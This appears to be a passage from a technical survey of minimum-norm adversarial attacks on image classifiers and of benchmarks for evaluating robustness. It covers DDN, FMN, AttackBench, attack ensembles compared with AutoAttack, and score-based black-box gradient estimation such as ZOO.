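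The size of the perturbation depends on when the correction is applied. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool alone gave a median ℓ2 distance of 0.15 using 14 gradients. Correcting after every DeepFool step gave 0.13 with 22 gradients, and waiting to correct until DeepFool had crossed the boundary gave 0.10 with 32. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suspect that correcting too often undoes DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

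### Carlini–Wagner: a penalty in place of the constraint

Carlini and Wagner's attack puts the constraint into the quantity to be minimised. Its ℓ2 version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i, 0).

The second term is positive while the correct class has the highest logit and zero once another class overtakes it. The weight c sets how much larger the perturbation can get for a given gain in the logits. To keep pixels in range, the attack writes each one as (tanh(u) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for any u, and optimises u instead.

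The difficulty is choosing c. In the linear example, suppose the attack moves a distance t along the normal. The score falls from 5 to 5 − 5t, so until it reaches the boundary, the attack minimises t² + c(5 − 5t), which is lowest at t = 2.5c. With c = 0.2, the attack stops at t = 0.5, halfway to the boundary, and fails. To reach the boundary at t = 1, c must be at least 0.4.

For any linear score, the smallest weight c that works is twice the distance to the boundary divided by the length of the gradient. The tester doesn't know that distance, since finding it is the purpose of the attack. If the tester instead chooses a huge c, the misclassification term dominates every step, and an attack with limited iterations tends to finish with a larger perturbation than necessary.

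The attack therefore uses binary search to choose c, running a full optimisation for each value it tries. Rony and colleagues found that, across a set of MNIST images, the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained models often needed a larger c. Going by the formula for linear scores, this may be because their decision boundaries are usually further from the images.

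In 2016, Carlini and Wagner's three attacks, for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* also reports smaller perturbations than earlier attacks in every comparison. In one case, changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel fooled an ImageNet network.

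But the attack requires a great deal of computation. On CIFAR-10, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues counted 90,000 gradient computations per image, which matches nine values of c with 10,000 iterations each. Rony and colleagues needed more than 35 hours to attack 1,000 ImageNet images.

### DDN: a radius that grows and shrinks

Rony and colleagues' own attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), took less than ten minutes on the same task and found smaller perturbations. It has no penalty weight. Like PGD, it projects onto a set of known shape, but it changes the radius as it goes. It starts with a radius ε of 1 and repeats these steps:

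1. Compute the gradient of cross-entropy, scale it to length α and add it to the perturbation.
2. If the point before this step was misclassified, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise, multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale the perturbation to length ε and clip the pixels to their valid range.

The attack returns the smallest perturbation that changed the label. Like PGD, it uses only the gradient's direction, and it grows or shrinks the radius based only on the label.

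Near a good solution, successes and failures tend to alternate. Each success-failure pair multiplies the radius by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ². With γ = 0.05, the radius changes by 5% at each step but falls by only 0.25% over each pair, so the search becomes finer without any change to γ.

The starting radius matters in short runs. If the true distance is 0.1 and γ is 0.05, shrinking the radius from 1 to 0.1 takes 45 successes in a row. A run of 100 iterations then has only 55 left for refinement.

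### FMN: the same idea in other norms

DDN works only in ℓ2. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), which Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, also covers ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. It needs no starting radius. Until it finds its first adversarial example, it sets the radius with the linear distance formula:

ε = ‖δ‖p + |S| / ‖∇S‖q,

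where ‖·‖q is the dual norm. The estimate is exact for a linear score, and on a network it brings the attack near the boundary quickly.

After the first success, FMN adjusts the radius as DDN does, multiplying it by 1 − γ after a success and by 1 + γ after a failure. After a success, it also caps the radius at the size of the smallest successful perturbation found so far. γ shrinks along a cosine curve during the run, from 0.05 or 0.3 down to 0.0001 in Pintor and colleagues' tests, so the swings across the boundary get smaller.

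Between these changes, FMN takes a gradient step on the margin loss and projects the result onto the ball. DDN instead rescales every perturbation to the full radius. Pintor and colleagues argue that rescaling works poorly in norms other than ℓ2, especially ℓ0 and ℓ1, because it stops the attack from exploring nearby points. In ℓ0, FMN's projection keeps the ε largest changes to the input and sets the others to zero.

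A smallest-perturbation attack can also do well at a fixed radius. Pintor and colleagues ran FMN and PGD for 1,000 queries each on two ordinary ImageNet networks. On ResNet-18, FMN found adversarial examples within an ℓ2 radius of 0.15 for 65.8% of images, compared with 61.7% for PGD. FMN beat PGD in five of the six combinations of network and norm, and tied in the sixth.

### Moving along the boundary

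DDN and FMN repeatedly cross the boundary and come back. Other attacks use the normal to move along it.

The Brendel and Bethge attack starts from an input that the model labels differently from the original image, such as an image of another class. Ten steps of binary search between this input and the original bring it close to the boundary. Each iteration then solves a small optimisation problem to find the point closest to the original that lies on a linear approximation of the boundary, has valid pixel values and is within a distance ρ of the current point. The limit ρ defines a trust region, in which the linear approximation should still be accurate.

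In the curved example, the attack could start at (1, 0), where S = 1. The first halving lands on the boundary at (0.5, 0), where the normal is (2, −0.5). The point on the linearised boundary nearest to the origin is (0.471, −0.118), at a distance of 0.485. This point is 0.12 from the current one, so a trust region with ρ = 0.2 allows the move. After one iteration, the attack is almost at the nearest boundary point, but S = −0.01 at its new position, so it still has to cross the boundary. With a much smaller ρ, the attack would need several iterations to get this close.

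The drawbacks are that the tester has to supply a misclassified starting point and that each iteration takes longer. On one CIFAR-10 model in ℓ∞, Pintor and colleagues measured 61 milliseconds per query, compared with 25 for FMN.

FAB, Croce and Hein's attack, can start from the original image. Each iteration linearises the boundary at the current point and projects both that point and the original image onto this linear approximation. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections, extended slightly to cross the boundary. Projecting the current point keeps the attack close to the boundary, while projecting the original image pulls it towards a smaller perturbation. If the new point is misclassified, FAB moves it partway back towards the original.

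In its usual settings, FAB gives the original's projection a weight of at most 0.1. SuperDeepFool's correction is close to giving that projection all the weight, and it then uses DeepFool to find the boundary again. FAB takes smaller steps but needs more of them. Its untargeted version also needs gradients for every class, as DeepFool does. The targeted version, which AutoAttack uses, targets one rival class at a time.

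*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) introduced boundary projection, an ℓ2 attack designed to find small perturbations in few iterations. The attack first follows the gradient until the label changes. After that, it moves parallel to the boundary to shorten the perturbation when the current point is misclassified, and along the normal to cross the boundary again when the point is correctly classified. The changes in the perturbation's length get smaller as the run goes on.

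The point where DeepFool stopped in the curved example shows why moving parallel to the boundary helps. The perturbation there has length 0.595, with perpendicular components of 0.436 along the normal and 0.404 along the boundary. The component along the boundary does almost nothing to change the label, so removing it shortens the perturbation and changes S only slightly.

### Adjusting the penalty during the attack

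Carlini and Wagner's attack keeps c fixed during each run, whereas primal-dual methods adjust the weight, usually written λ, as the attack proceeds. They raise λ while the model still classifies the input correctly and lower it once the label has changed, which shifts the optimization toward shrinking the perturbation.

In the linear example, suppose λ starts at 0.2 and each update adds 0.05 times the remaining score. The first solution is t = 0.5, with a score of 2.5, so λ rises to 0.325. The next is t = 0.81, with a score of 0.94, and λ rises to 0.372. The weight approaches 0.4 and t approaches 1, without a separate search. (This assumes that the attack minimises fully between updates. In practice it takes only a gradient step or so, which is what makes the method cheap.)

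PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) combines this idea with a way to handle norms that lack smooth gradients. It takes a gradient step to encourage misclassification, then a "proximal" step that shrinks the perturbation according to the chosen norm. For the ℓ1 norm, the proximal step moves every coordinate of the perturbation towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.05, the perturbation (0.50, −0.03) becomes (0.45, 0). For ℓ0, the standard step removes changes below a threshold and leaves the rest unchanged. Scionis and colleagues replaced this step with a smoother rule that also shrinks the remaining changes, to get perturbations with fewer changed coordinates.

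ALMA uses an augmented Lagrangian, which is the same kind of weighted objective with an extra penalty that grows faster than the constraint violation. This keeps the optimization stable while λ is still far from the right value. Scionis and colleagues use ALMA in ℓ1 and ℓ2, and PDPGD in all four norms.

The ℓ0 norm causes an additional problem. A small adjustment to a coordinate that has already changed leaves the count the same, so the perturbation's size has no more of a useful gradient than the label does. The attack σ-zero replaces the count with

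Σ_i δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ),

where σ is a small positive number. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 contributes 0.996, almost a full count, while a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. This sum has a gradient, so the attack can lower it while raising S. It also sets changes below a threshold to zero, raising the threshold after a success and lowering it after a failure. The threshold plays much the same part as the radius in DDN.

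### Reported sizes and costs

Pintor and colleagues compared five attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Each attack had several settings, and the table gives the median ℓ2 distance with the best setting for each image and with the best single setting for all images. The query column shows how many queries each attack took to come within 10% of its result at 1,000 queries.

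| Attack | Median, best setting per image | Median, single setting | Queries to come within 10% | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 0.66 | 0.77 | 18 | 84 ms |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.67 | 0.86 | 67 | 26 ms |
| Brendel–Bethge | 0.63 | 0.86 | 22 | 27 ms |
| DDN | 0.64 | 0.66 | 13 | 24 ms |
| FMN | 0.61 | 0.67 | 28 | 25 ms |

The attacks perform similarly when tuned for each image. With a single setting for all images, DDN and FMN barely get worse, while the Brendel and Bethge attack loses more than a third of its accuracy. This difference matters when queries are limited, because tuning for each image meant running each attack 10 to 16 times. The query column is a weak measure of overall quality, because an attack that settles early on a poor solution has a low query count.

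The gaps are wider in ℓ1. On the same network, with the best setting per image, the median perturbation sizes were 3.04 for FMN, 3.75 for the Brendel and Bethge attack and 4.79 for FAB. FMN came within 10% of its final result after 48 queries, while the Brendel and Bethge attack took 674 and FAB took 124. In ℓ∞, all three medians were between 0.032 and 0.033.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran a larger set of ℓ2 attacks on two versions of ResNet-50 for ImageNet:

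| Attack | Ordinary model: median | Gradients | Adversarially trained: median | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 23 | 1.36 | 34 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.21 | 82,667 | 1.17 | 52,000 |
| DDN | 0.17 | 1,000 | 1.10 | 1,000 |
| FMN | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.10 | 900 | 0.81 | 900 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 0.85 | 100 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 37 | 0.80 | 49 |

DeepFool's median perturbations were three times as large as SuperDeepFool's on the ordinary model and 70% larger on the robust one. The Carlini–Wagner attack did poorly for the computation it used, so its reputation for accuracy on smaller images may not carry over to ImageNet.

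SuperDeepFool probably saves fewer gradient computations than it appears to. It stops on its own, while DDN, FMN and ALMA use every iteration they are given. Pintor and colleagues' results suggest that DDN and FMN can get close to their final perturbation sizes in a few dozen queries, at least on CIFAR-10. A fairer comparison would record the smallest perturbation each attack has found after each gradient computation.

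An attack can also find much larger perturbations when it runs for fewer iterations. On a robust MNIST model, ALMA found the smallest median perturbation, 1.26, in 1,000 iterations, but with only 100 its median was about four times as large. SuperDeepFool reached a median of 1.37 with 52 gradients. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on less than 5% of the images despite using 90,000 gradients.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also replaced AutoAttack's targeted APGD stage with SuperDeepFool and tested both versions on six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The original version used an average of 721 to 1,469 gradients per image, depending on the model, and the new one used 432 to 715. Accuracy under the new version was lower on four models, the same on one and higher on one. Two of the drops were about 4 points. Drops that large are hard to reconcile with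 their separate finding that SuperDeepFool and targeted APGD fooled nearly the same images.

### What tuning FMN gained

FMN's results were weakest in ℓ∞, the most common norm for testing robustness. Floris, Mura and colleagues tried to improve it by searching automatically over its loss, optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps) and step-size schedule (*Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, 2023).

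When the attack was tuned on a small sample of CIFAR-10 images and nine robust models, the choice of loss mattered far more than the other settings. Across optimisers and schedules, the average accuracy under attack was between 64% and 68% with the margin loss and between 83% and 96% with cross-entropy. AutoAttack reduced the same models' average accuracy to 64%, so a tester who chose cross-entropy would have badly overestimated their robustness.

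In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) extended the search to 12 robust models and added the DLR loss. They also replaced FMN's usual step, which scales the gradient to a fixed ℓ2 length, with one that uses only the gradient's signs. For each of the 12 combinations of loss, optimiser and schedule, they ran 32 trials of Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next settings using a statistical model fitted to the earlier results.

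DLR usually did best. On six of the nine CIFAR-10 models, the top combination was DLR with ordinary gradient descent and a cosine schedule, which is close to the original FMN. Cross-entropy was no longer far behind, and on one model it came second with a median of 0.0520 against 0.0518. The switch to gradient signs may explain why, though Mura and colleagues did not test that separately.

On new images, the combination ranked first in tuning lowered measured accuracy more than standard FMN did on all 12 models. The difference was 1.9 to 3.9 points on CIFAR-10, with an average of 2.7, and 1.9 to 2.6 points on ImageNet. Part of this difference may be due to a weak baseline, because the standard FMN runs used an initial step size of 1, while Pintor and colleagues had chosen among 10, 100 and 1,000 for ℓ∞.

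The comparison with APGD was closer. Mura and colleagues report that tuned FMN beat APGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models, but they compared the best of three FMN runs with the better of two APGD runs. On its own, the top-ranked FMN combination won on four models, tied on one and lost on four. On the three ImageNet models, it won by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

Tuned FMN has a clearer advantage when the tester wants distances rather than accuracy at one radius. APGD can find distances only by running at several radii, halving the range each time. On a batch of 128 images, five such runs took 18 to 20 seconds, while one run of tuned FMN took about 5. The median distances, 0.054 and 0.053, are effectively tied because five halvings locate each distance only to within 1/255, about 0.004.

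Those times exclude tuning, which took about 263 seconds for each combination. At a saving of 13 to 15 seconds per batch, it takes roughly 20 batches, or 2,500 images, to recover the time spent tuning one combination. Tuning all 12 takes about 12 times as long. For a small test set, it makes more sense to start with the combination that won most often.

### APGDmin: one run instead of several

Scionis and colleagues (2026) avoid the repeated runs by building a changing radius into APGD. Their attack, APGDmin, works in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. It sets and adjusts its radius much as FMN does.

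The rest comes from APGD, with two adjustments. The step size is proportional to the radius, since a step that suits a large ball would overshoot in a small one. When the attack halves its step size at a checkpoint, it returns to its best adversarial example rather than to the point with the highest loss. The ℓ1 version keeps ℓ1-APGD's sparse steps and its exact projection onto the permitted pixel range.

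The evidence for APGDmin comes mainly from its use in combination with other attacks. Scionis and colleagues used an automatic procedure to divide 4,000 passes among several attacks, and it gave APGDmin 2,900 of them in ℓ1 and 3,200 in ℓ∞. APGDmin received 1,600 in ℓ2, where DDN, ALMA and a primal-dual attack were also available.

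## Choosing gradient attacks and dividing a budget among them

Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, but their results are hard to compare because each paper uses its own models, measure of success and number of passes. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran the same test on 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the inventors' own code. They used five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. One model in each group is an ordinary network, and the rest have some defence.

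### A common test

AttackBench runs each attack with its default settings. To enforce the limit of 2,000 passes per image without editing the attack's code, it wraps the model in a program that counts them. Once the attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns only the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running but makes no more progress. The wrapper also records the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run. Many implementations return the last one instead, which may be larger.

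Fixed-radius attacks don't look for the smallest perturbation, so Cinà and colleagues searched for it by running them at ten radii per image. The search doubles the radius after a failure and halves it after a success until both have occurred, then runs a binary search between the failing and succeeding radii. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each gets about 100 iterations.

These rules disadvantage attacks that need long runs or careful tuning. The Carlini–Wagner attack, for example, had to complete its whole search for a penalty weight within the 2,000 passes.

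### Scoring an attack against the best known result

Nobody knows the true smallest perturbations, so AttackBench uses the smallest distance that any of the attacks found for each image. It then compares two robustness curves, one from the attack's own distances and one from the best distances:

score = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

Here ρ is the accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the radius at which accuracy reaches zero under the best distances. A is the area under the attack's curve and A* is the area under the best curve, both from 0 to ε₀.

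Suppose a model classifies four images correctly and the best distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Then ρ is 1 and ε₀ is 0.4. The area under the best curve is the average distance, 0.25. An attack that finds distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 has an area of 0.275, because the curve stops at 0.4 and so the 0.6 counts as 0.4. Its score is (0.4 − 0.275) / (0.4 − 0.25) = 0.83.

The attack loses points only on the second image. The fourth doesn't affect the score, because even the best distance for it equals ε₀ and earns no credit. But a very hard image widens the scale used to score all the others. If the best distance for the fourth image were 1.0 and the attack failed on it completely, the score would rise to 0.96 even if the attack did no better on the other three. A one-point difference in score can therefore mean more on one model than on another.

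### Which attacks lead

Cinà and colleagues rank attacks by their average score over the models. The table shows the leaders, with scores as percentages.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2, APGD 90.9 | APGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3 |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9, APGD 92.9 | DDN 98.6, targeted APGD 98.1 |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD 97.6, APGD 97.5 | Targeted APGD 99.2, PDPGD and FMN 98.2 |

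APGD does well even though it is a fixed-radius attack and has to divide its passes among ten radii. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) single out σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as consistently the best. This overrates PDPGD in ℓ0, where it scored only 39.3 on CIFAR-10.

The averages can also hide an attack that suits one type of model. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Wang and colleagues, ALMA had the highest ℓ2 score, 98.4 against 96.6 for DDN. ALMA missed the overall top five partly because it scored 37.6 on the Xiao model, whose gradients are misleading. FAB scored 95.6 on the Wang model but 1.2 on the Xiao model. DDN leads because it scored at least 83.2 on every CIFAR-10 model.

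Some attacks are much faster than the leading attacks but find worse perturbations. VFGA, an ℓ0 attack that stops as soon as it succeeds, averaged 406 passes on CIFAR-10 and scored 80.2. On ImageNet it found no adversarial example for 36% of the images. FGSM used 60 passes in ℓ∞, including the search for a radius, and scored 62.9. DeepFool used 511 passes in ℓ2 and scored 40.6.

In ℓ1 on ImageNet, some attacks offer a better trade-off between strength and running time. PDPGD came within a point of APGD in less than a third of the time (339 seconds against 1,086). EAD, a relative of the Carlini–Wagner attack, scored 90.7 in 78 seconds with 609 passes, but it scored only 70 on CIFAR-10.

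Nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient, as PGD does. None of the attacks in first place uses a fixed step size, and most of the strong ones shrink their steps during the run. Momentum and more elaborate optimisers are less common. These are only patterns among the top attacks, because Cinà and colleagues did not test each feature separately. Normalising alone is not enough to make an attack strong, since FGSM does it too.

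### The same attack in different libraries

The choice of library can matter as much as the choice of attack. With ℓ1 perturbations on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9 with the original code and about 26 with the version in ART, a widely used toolbox. ART's version starts from five random points at each radius instead of one, so it used up its passes before trying smaller radii. A tester who needs only one radius might not have this problem, because all the starts would be at that radius.

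On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 36.2 in ℓ2 and 39.1 in ℓ∞, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9 and 97.0. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used DLR. The difference in loss alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of almost 60 points, since the original code scored 97.5 in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

Other differences look like bugs. In ℓ2 on one CIFAR-10 model, BIM, an early form of PGD, scored 95.0 with the Foolbox library and 0.7 with ART. The TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes. Its success rate on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 5.2%, the same as the network's error rate without any attack. When Cinà and colleagues ran it in ℓ∞ on one image at a time instead of 128, it was among the best, so the bug is probably in how it handles batches.

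The strongest implementations mostly came from AdvLib, Foolbox and the inventors' code. Before relying on an implementation, a tester can count its passes and compare its result with a second library's on a few dozen images. Either check would have caught the TorchAttacks fault.

### Choosing attacks that complement each other

No attack scored 100 in any norm, so a combination should do better than any single attack. The difficulty is deciding how many queries to give each one.

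Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automated this decision for a single radius in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the one that breaks the most additional images per iteration, trying different run lengths for each. They proved that its success rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible for the same number of iterations. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that adding attacks to the collection never increases the number of new images another attack would break.

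The guarantee covers only the model and images used to build the combination, but in practice the combinations also worked well on other models. Liu and colleagues built one for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each on a single CIFAR-10 model, and tested them on 45 defended models from RobustBench. The combinations did at least as well as AutoAttack and another existing combination on all but one model, and reduced accuracy below the previous lowest on 29.

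In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis and colleagues apply the same idea to whole robustness curves. Their procedure either adds a new attack or extends one already chosen, whichever most increases the AttackBench score per added query.

The four-image example shows why the attacks that score highest individually may not form the best combination. The first attack found perturbation sizes of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. A second that finds 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 also scores 0.83, but adding it to the first doesn't raise the score. A third that finds 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 scores only 0.67, but it does better on the second image, and combining it with the first raises the score to 1.

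If the third attack uses 500 queries, it gains 0.033 per 100 queries. Suppose 100 more queries would reduce the first attack's distance on the second image from 0.3 to 0.25. That gains 0.083, so the procedure extends the first attack before adding the third.

### The 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000-query ensembles

Scionis and colleagues used 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. They used 17 of the models to choose attacks and kept the other 13 for testing. They chose from seven attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, and each run could use up to 1,000 queries. The procedure could also add runs from five random starting points, for attacks that support them, and runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.

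For each norm, it produced three combinations, which Scionis and colleagues call ensembles. The table gives the queries per image for each attack, counting repeated runs.

| Norm | Attack | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 3,200 | 5,900 | 8,500 |
| | PDPGD | 600 | 1,900 | 3,200 |
| | FMN | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| ℓ1 | APGDmin | 2,900 | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| | PDPGD | 800 | 1,700 | 2,700 |
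| | FMN | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| ℓ2 | PDGD | 1,400 | 4,300 | 6,100 |
| | APGDmin | 1,600 | 2,700 | 2,900 |
| | ALMA | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| ℓ∞ | APGDmin | 3,200 | 7,000 | 7,500 |
| | PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 3,500 |
| | FMN | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

PDGD is a primal-dual attack like PDPGD but without the proximal step. APGDmin runs with both the cross-entropy and DLR losses in all three of its norms.

DDN, the AttackBench leader in ℓ2, was in the pool but got no queries, presumably because the other attacks already covered what it finds. In the largest ensembles, extra starting points and target classes use 8,700 to 10,200 of the 12,000 queries. After the first runs, repeating a good attack with a new starting point or target class evidently helps more than running it longer.

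Each ensemble contains the smaller ones, so a tester can begin with 4,000 queries and continue the same runs later. Building the ensembles required running every attack on the reference models, and the query counts exclude those runs. Testers who reuse the published allocations don't have to repeat them. Average scores on the 13 new models were within 0.4 points of those on the original 17, so the allocations also transfer well.

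### Comparison with AutoAttack

AutoAttack reports only whether it succeeds at a given radius. To get a curve, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten radii for each model and joined the results with straight lines. The 12,000-query ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack's score on all 13 new models in ℓ1, on 12 in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ∞. The gain was largest in ℓ2, where the ensemble averaged 99.6 and AutoAttack averaged 97.1. AutoAttack has no standard ℓ0 version to compare with, but the ensemble scored between 98.1 and 99.8 in that norm.

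AutoAttack outperformed the ensembles in ℓ2 on a CIFAR-10 model that Zhong and colleagues trained against ℓ0 attacks. In ℓ∞, it outperformed them on Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and on an ImageNet model by Salman and colleagues. The largest of these leads was 0.18 points. The best distances used for scoring came from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles, which may favour the ensembles in this comparison.

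Accuracy at the usual radius avoids that problem, and AutoAttack does better on this measure. The table shows for how many of the 13 new models the ensemble lowered accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack did.

| Norm | AutoAttack's average queries | 4,000-query ensemble | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1,565 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 4,322 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 5,062 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

In ℓ2, the smallest ensemble used about as many queries as AutoAttack and was at least as strong on every model. On one ImageNet model, it reduced accuracy to 16.8%, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy on eight models, even when the ensemble used 12,000 queries, but only by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. The largest difference was on Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet model, where AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 32.2% with 3,244 queries per image and the largest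 ensemble reduced it to 33.1%.

Scionis and colleagues count the ensembles' full allowance on every image, while AutoAttack skips images it has already broken. A tester who cares about only one radius could also stop the ensembles once they break an image, so the table overstates the computation they would need for that test.

### When robustness curves cross

Suppose the smallest perturbation that fools model P is 0.4 for each of four test images, and for model Q the smallest perturbations are 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. At a radius of 0.35, P is 100% accurate under attack and Q is 50% accurate. At 0.5, P falls to 0% and Q stays at 50%. A leaderboard that uses 0.35 would therefore correctly rank P first, and one that uses 0.5 would correctly rank Q first.

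Scionis and colleagues found real cases in which the ranking of models depends on the perturbation radius. At the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5, Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model is 71.1% accurate under AutoAttack, and a model that Maini and colleagues trained against three norms at once is 58.9% accurate. At larger radii the order reverses. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 models by AutoAttack accuracy at ten ℓ2 radii, 17 moved at least five places. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places. Some of these moves probably come from very small or very large radii, where the models' accuracies are close together.

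They propose the Defense Optimality Index, which doesn't require choosing a radius. For each image, they take the largest distance that any model achieves. They then divide the area under a model's curve by the area under the curve for those largest distances. In the example, the largest distances are 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, which sum to 2.3. P's distances sum to 1.6 and Q's to 2.0, so P scores 70% and Q scores 87%.

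The index gives robustness at large radii the same weight as robustness at small ones, which is still a choice. In ℓ2, Maini and colleagues' model scores 60.4 and Wang and colleagues' scores 59.5, even though the latter does 12 points better at radius 0.5 and is the better choice for someone who expects only small perturbations. The index also depends on which models are compared, since adding a strong one can lower the others' scores.

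The norm changes the ranking more than the radius does. A CIFAR-10 model that Gowal and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks ranks first of 20 in ℓ∞ and 16th in ℓ2. Another, which Jiang and colleagues trained against ℓ1 attacks, ranks first in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ∞. On ImageNet, however, three models by Singh and colleagues rank in the top four in every norm.

### A rule of choice

With up to about 1,000 queries per image, it is best to run one strong attack from a checked implementation. To measure accuracy at one ℓ∞ radius, one option is APGD with the DLR loss, which takes 200 queries for 100 iterations. Another, which takes the same number of queries, is the Probability Margin Attack from *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. It increases the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class, and it beat other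 single attacks on leading robust models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But because its loss uses probabilities, it can saturate on very confident models, as cross-entropy does. To find the smallest adversarial perturbation, the best single attacks are σ-zero for ℓ0, APGDmin for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and DDN for ℓ2 (or ALMA if the model is adversarially trained).

If even that takes too much compute, it is safer to use fewer images than fewer iterations. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, and the result is as likely to be too low as too high. Stopping early can only make the model look more robust, by an amount the tester doesn't know. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reduced both images and iterations, and its accuracies were only about 0.5 points above the RobustBench leaderboard, but the error can be much larger, as it was for ViT-B/16.

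With around 4,000 queries, the smallest ensemble is the better choice for a full curve in any norm and for a single ℓ2 radius. For a single ℓ1 or ℓ∞ radius, AutoAttack is stronger on most models, though in ℓ∞ it can need 6,000 or more queries on robust ones. A budget of 4,000 queries is also usually enough to rank models. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the Defense Optimality Index gave the same order with 4,000 queries as with 12,000.

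A tester can also reject a weak model at this stage. More queries can only lower a robustness curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, it will stay below. In ℓ∞, 4,000 queries were enough to place Maini and colleagues' model below Gowal and colleagues' at every radius, which saved 8,000 queries per image.

With 12,000 queries or more, the largest ensemble gives the most accurate curve. For a single radius, the tester can run AutoAttack first, then run the ensemble on the images it doesn't fool, counting an image as robust only if both fail. AutoAttack also includes a score-based attack, which the ensemble lacks.

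## With confidence scores but no gradients

A backward pass gives a gradient attack all d slopes at once. A tester who sees only scores gets the value of S at one point per query. Two nearby points give one slope, along the direction v that separates them:

slope along v ≈ (S(x + hv) − S(x)) / h, for a small h.

In the linear example, the slope along (1, 1) is 7, the sum of the two coordinates' slopes, 3 and 4. From this measurement alone, an attacker can't tell how much each coordinate contributes.

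The tester can compute the margin loss from either logits or probabilities, because the difference between two classes' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. The exception is when the model rounds a small probability to zero.

Attacks need far fewer queries with confidence scores than with labels alone. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05. The median successful attack took 11,550 queries with scores and 2.7 million with only the top label.

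### One coordinate at a time

The most direct approach is to estimate the gradient and run a gradient attack with the estimate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did this for the Carlini–Wagner attack. They estimated the slope of the loss F in coordinate i as

(F(x + h·e_i) − F(x − h·e_i)) / 2h,

where e_i changes only coordinate i and h is 0.0001. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 coordinates, so a single full gradient would need 536,406 queries.

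In each iteration, ZOO picks 128 coordinates at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries and updates only those coordinates, which avoids computing a full gradient. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, its untargeted attacks always succeeded, with an average ℓ2 distance of 0.20, compared with 0.18 for the version that uses true gradients.

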